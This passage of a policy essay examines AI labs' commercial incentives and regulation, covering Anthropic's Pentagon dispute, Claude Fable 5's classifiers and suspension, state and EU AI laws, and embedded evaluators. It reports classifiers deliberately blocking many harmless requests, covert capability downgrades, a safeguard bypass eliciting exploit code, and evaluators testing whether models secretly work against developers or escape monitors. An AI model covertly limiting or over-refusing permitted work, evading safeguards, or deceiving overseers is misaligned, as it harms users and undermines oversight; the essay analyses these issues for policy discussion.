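Researchers' trust is probably worth something to a lab, as Leike's move to Anthropic and the discontent at DeepMind over Google's Pentagon deal suggest. But Anthropic also offered recruits shares that were rising fast, so safety can't explain all of its success in hiring.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic turned down the kind of deal that Google accepted. It had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose.

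In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The following month the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). WGCU reported that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the case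 depended on the company's actions rather than its motives. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block permitted military tasks.

The court accepted Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour as evidence of a security risk, though Anthropic regards that control as a protection. That reasoning should worry any lab that trains its models to refuse some requests.

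On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

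The lost contract's full value is less than 1% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September. The ruling also lets the Pentagon forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department, though it doesn't ban Claude from the whole federal government. A company with a few defence contracts might find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

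This is still some of the best evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, and Anthropic kept its position after the government retaliated. But the principle concerns how a customer uses Claude, so Anthropic could hold to it without slowing model development.

### Refusals and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a hacker. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a stricter filter misses fewer dangerous ones. Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests from customers than dangerous ones. If 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

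When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. At first the company also downgraded some requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), and within days Anthropic agreed to make these downgrades visible. The company justified the downgrades partly on national security grounds and partly by its ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems (Fortune, 2026), so they protected its business as well as the public.

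The suspension began on 12 June because of a safety concern. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

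By the company's account in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the danger was slight, because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. If that is right, Anthropic lost sales to a false alarm. A rough estimate of the loss, assuming that Fable 5 would have raised revenue by a tenth, is

$11.56 billion × 10% × 18/91 ≈ $230 million

Customers could still use older Claude models, and some may have bought more later. The suspension also fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so it doesn't directly explain the third-quarter slowdown. It may, however, have made some businesses wary of depending on Claude.

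The episode gives labs a commercial reason to build strong safeguards, since a government that doubts the safeguards can take the product off the market. To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which brings in much of the company's revenue.

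### The rule about stored data

Labs can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests over time, so when Anthropic released Fable 5, it kept customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Businesses whose agreements barred Anthropic from storing anything could keep those agreements only by staying on older models. This was a serious obstacle for banks and hospitals with sensitive records, and thezvi lists it among the causes of the slow third quarter.

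Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September after businesses objected, a month after OpenAI announced its own alternative (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The Stack reported that under Anthropic's new system, customers will keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software can still look for misuse. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, and it may preserve most of the protection without the loss of privacy.

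However, the new system wasn't ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a phased rollout starting later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic gave up some of its ability to investigate misuse. Customers' objections and a rival's better offer had weakened a safeguard, at least temporarily.

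### Protection that customers don't pay for

A business that buys Claude suffers directly if the model leaks its data, follows an attacker's hidden instructions or invents a figure in a report. The business can test for these problems before buying and switch suppliers if they continue. Competition should therefore reward labs for fixing them.

Protection against catastrophes is harder to sell because most of the victims wouldn't be customers. A company that uses Claude to write software gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, but it notices when the filter blocks its own harmless requests. It also can't easily tell whether a lab prevented a disaster or was just lucky.

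Even a lab that considers only its shareholders has some reason to prevent a catastrophe, but its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage by one in a thousand:

benefit to everyone = $10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

benefit to shareholders, at most = $1.5 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1.5 billion

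The precaution would bring society five times what it costs the company, but the company would still lose money on it. Insurance could correct this if insurers charged careless labs more, but Anthropic doubts that the whole industry could cover such an accident. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance issue that could affect all of society.

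A careful lab also shares the reputational benefit of its care with its rivals. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So Anthropic's precautions protect OpenAI's sales as well as its own, and Anthropic can lose customers over OpenAI's mistakes. Each lab therefore has a reason to share safety techniques with its rivals, but also to let them pay for the research.

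## Rules and agreements that would bind every competitor

A lab that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a rival with a newer one. If every lab has to wait three weeks, customers can't switch to a newer model, and most will still buy when the wait is over. Disclosure rules work similarly. A lab that publishes a bad test result looks worse than a rival that hides the same result, unless the rival has to publish too. So far, lawmakers have done much more about disclosure than about delay.

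### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a fifth of the operations in the example of a $700 million training run. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework every year, explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Developers can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.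 Under *SB 53*, the state receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which the public can't obtain through a records request.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment.

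California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 yet. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, while monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

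SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the case. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Reporting rules also work only if the lab notices an incident. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

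OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Unlike a common rule, a lawsuit does single out one company, punishing it after an accident. That company's rivals may become more careful, or they may simply benefit from its difficulties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. The legislature first defined large developers by their computing power. It later switched to California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

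New York's RAISE Act requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers can remove trade secrets, but must justify the omissions and keep records of them. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive reports on incidents and on catastrophic risk.

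Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum fines are the same as New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can seek them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company followed its own framework. A lab with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with strict commitments.

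Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them part of a growing patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, considers them similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in every state.

The fines are tiny compared with the leading labs' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a three-week delay costs a lab $200 million, a $1 million fine won't make it wait. The threat of a public court case may be a stronger deterrent.

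### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to any company offering them in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers must give regulators technical documentation on request and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules on testing, security and incidents apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Thinking Machines' Inkling, trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would just exceed that threshold but falls far below California's.

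A code of practice gives developers a standard way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have done so yet. The maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, the limit would be:

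in 2026: $4.59 billion × 3% ≈ $140 million

in 2027: more than $33 billion × 3% ≈ at least $1 billion

The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so the EU law is the only one of the four that comes close to letting a regulator impose a delay. Under the code, developers may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves.

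### What the laws require labs to reveal

The four laws ask for far more safety information than information about methods:

| Information | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with permitted omissions | Given to regulators |
| Risk assessments | Summaries published with new models | Given to regulators |
| Serious incidents | Reported to the state | Reported to regulators |
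| Training data | Not required by these laws | Public summary |
| Architecture, training process and compute | Not required by these laws | Given to regulators on request, in confidence |

The laws don't require a lab to disclose anything that would help rivals build a better model, apart from the summary of training data, so they could make safety disclosure normal without reversing the decline in openness about methods. The trade-secret exceptions are more worrying, because a detail that a rival could use may also be one that an outsider needs to judge a risk.

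### Two calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the industry to pace its development. On 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each lab, then having the companies coordinate their pace, and finally seeking cooperation between countries.

Anthropic promised to begin embedding evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also responded publicly, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites their posts as support for the idea. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have named any embedded evaluators since.

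Evaluators alone don't slow a lab down, but they could make a later agreement to slow down more credible by giving each company some evidence that the others were keeping to it.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of its Risk Reports. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

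Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Trusted outsiders can examine much of this information and publish their conclusions. This could work well for a claim such as "our monitors catch most attempts to escape", but it works less well when the danger comes from the architecture that the evaluator METR isn't allowed to see.

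Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

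Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter against evaluators having other significant business with a lab they assess. Accenture isn't independent enough by that standard. METR is a much better choice, but it is one of only a handful of small non-profits, and they can't examine every frontier developer.

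### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI's programme is more limited than the one Altman promised. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring again.
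- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are substantial investigations, and OpenAI has agreed that it can't ask Apollo for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers Altman's pledge unmet. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

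Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

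Access to employees also matters, but evaluators will learn less if those employees are afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

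Neither company's published terms let an evaluator stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on real decisions. A clear public warning could still make it embarrassing for a lab to continue.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, put a board committee in charge of them, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though the later deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors makes it more definite.

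The accord also lets companies choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms, so Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's narrower agreements can both count as honouring it. It therefore does little to protect a lab that grants deep access against a rival that does the minimum. A company that misled the public about its compliance might be sued, much as California accuses OpenAI of giving false assurances about its testing, but a clear rule would work much better than the threat of a lawsuit.

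### Competition law

An agreement between labs to train more slowly could be illegal. Competition law in the US and the EU generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and this agreement would give customers fewer or later models. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

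Some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Companies can usually agree on testing standards, share information about security flaws and jointly lobby for a law. A lab can also publicly slow down and hope that others follow, as long as the labs haven't agreed to do so. For anything more, the labs could ask the US Department of Justice whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department can't prevent private lawsuits, though, so an exemption passed by Congress or a government limit on the pace of development would give the labs more protection.

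### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A legal agreement would still need a way to catch cheating, and outside estimates of computing power are far too rough for that. In the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 chips completed a $700 million training run in just under five months. That cluster is less than 6% of the 1.74 million chips OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025, and plausible estimates of OpenAI's total span a range of more than 900,000 chips. An inspector who could account for 90% of a lab's chips might still miss an entire frontier run.

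Inspectors with access to data centres and cloud contracts could detect more violations, and embedded evaluators might notice if part of a company had stopped discussing its work. But a lab could still describe a training run as safety research, or slow its training while using AI agents to find better methods. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could therefore have much less effect than its signatories expected.

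### Labs in other countries

American labs also worry that Chinese competitors would use a pause to catch up. State laws don't solve this, because most of their requirements don't apply to a foreign lab with revenue below $500 million or to a well-funded American lab that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. Open-weight developers that are only a few months behind could take customers from labs that held back for longer than that.

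The US can make this less likely by restricting exports of advanced chips, but its policy has been inconsistent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. In November the department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Tighter controls would give American labs more time to slow down together, though the labs might use the extra lead to keep racing each other.

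### The president and the new Congress

Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reported, and has shown no wish to slow the industry. His administration has tried to stop states from regulating it. In December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill resembling SB 53, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

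Congress may limit what states can require of AI developers. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original version would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Politico reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes.

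Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump could veto a national law that forces every lab to slow down. If everyone voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With about 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would have to persuade roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Such a law therefore looks unlikely before 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or a serious accident changes Republicans' minds, but disclosure rules have better prospects.

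### Do the leading labs want rules that hurt smaller rivals?

Critics suspect that large labs support regulation because they can afford to comply more easily than smaller competitors. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic at its recent revenue rate. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that differing state rules would be especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

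The existing state laws mostly avoid this problem because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, which gives start-ups below that threshold an advantage over Anthropic. The politics of SB 53 also don't fit the suspicion very well. Anthropic supported the bill, but several business groups representing large technology companies opposed it or demanded changes, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

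Schruers's group, CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate isn't evidence about the cost of frontier safety rules, which affect only a few companies.

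The suspicion is stronger for future rules. An agreement to freeze each lab's share of computing power would protect today's leaders from newcomers, as would a costly licence for every large training run. A fair limit would have to apply to the leaders' research as well as to newcomers.

### Openness and concentrated power

Some people oppose limits on AI because they fear concentrated power more than they fear a race between labs. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if "power is broadly distributed" and society can build up its defences as people use the technology. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belt laws instead of banning driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

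This is a reasonable objection to an agreement that lets a few companies and a government decide in private how fast AI should advance. But giving people access to a product doesn't give them control of it. OpenAI lets millions of people use its best models while keeping the weights and training methods secret, and it can change or withdraw the models at any time. Open weights distribute power much more widely, though they make it almost impossible to enforce a later agreement.

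Mandatory safety disclosure avoids much of this conflict because it gives the public, courts and smaller companies more information about the most powerful labs without handing anyone a dangerous model. A pacing agreement could offer the same protection if the labs had to publish its terms, the evaluators' findings and every exception they used.
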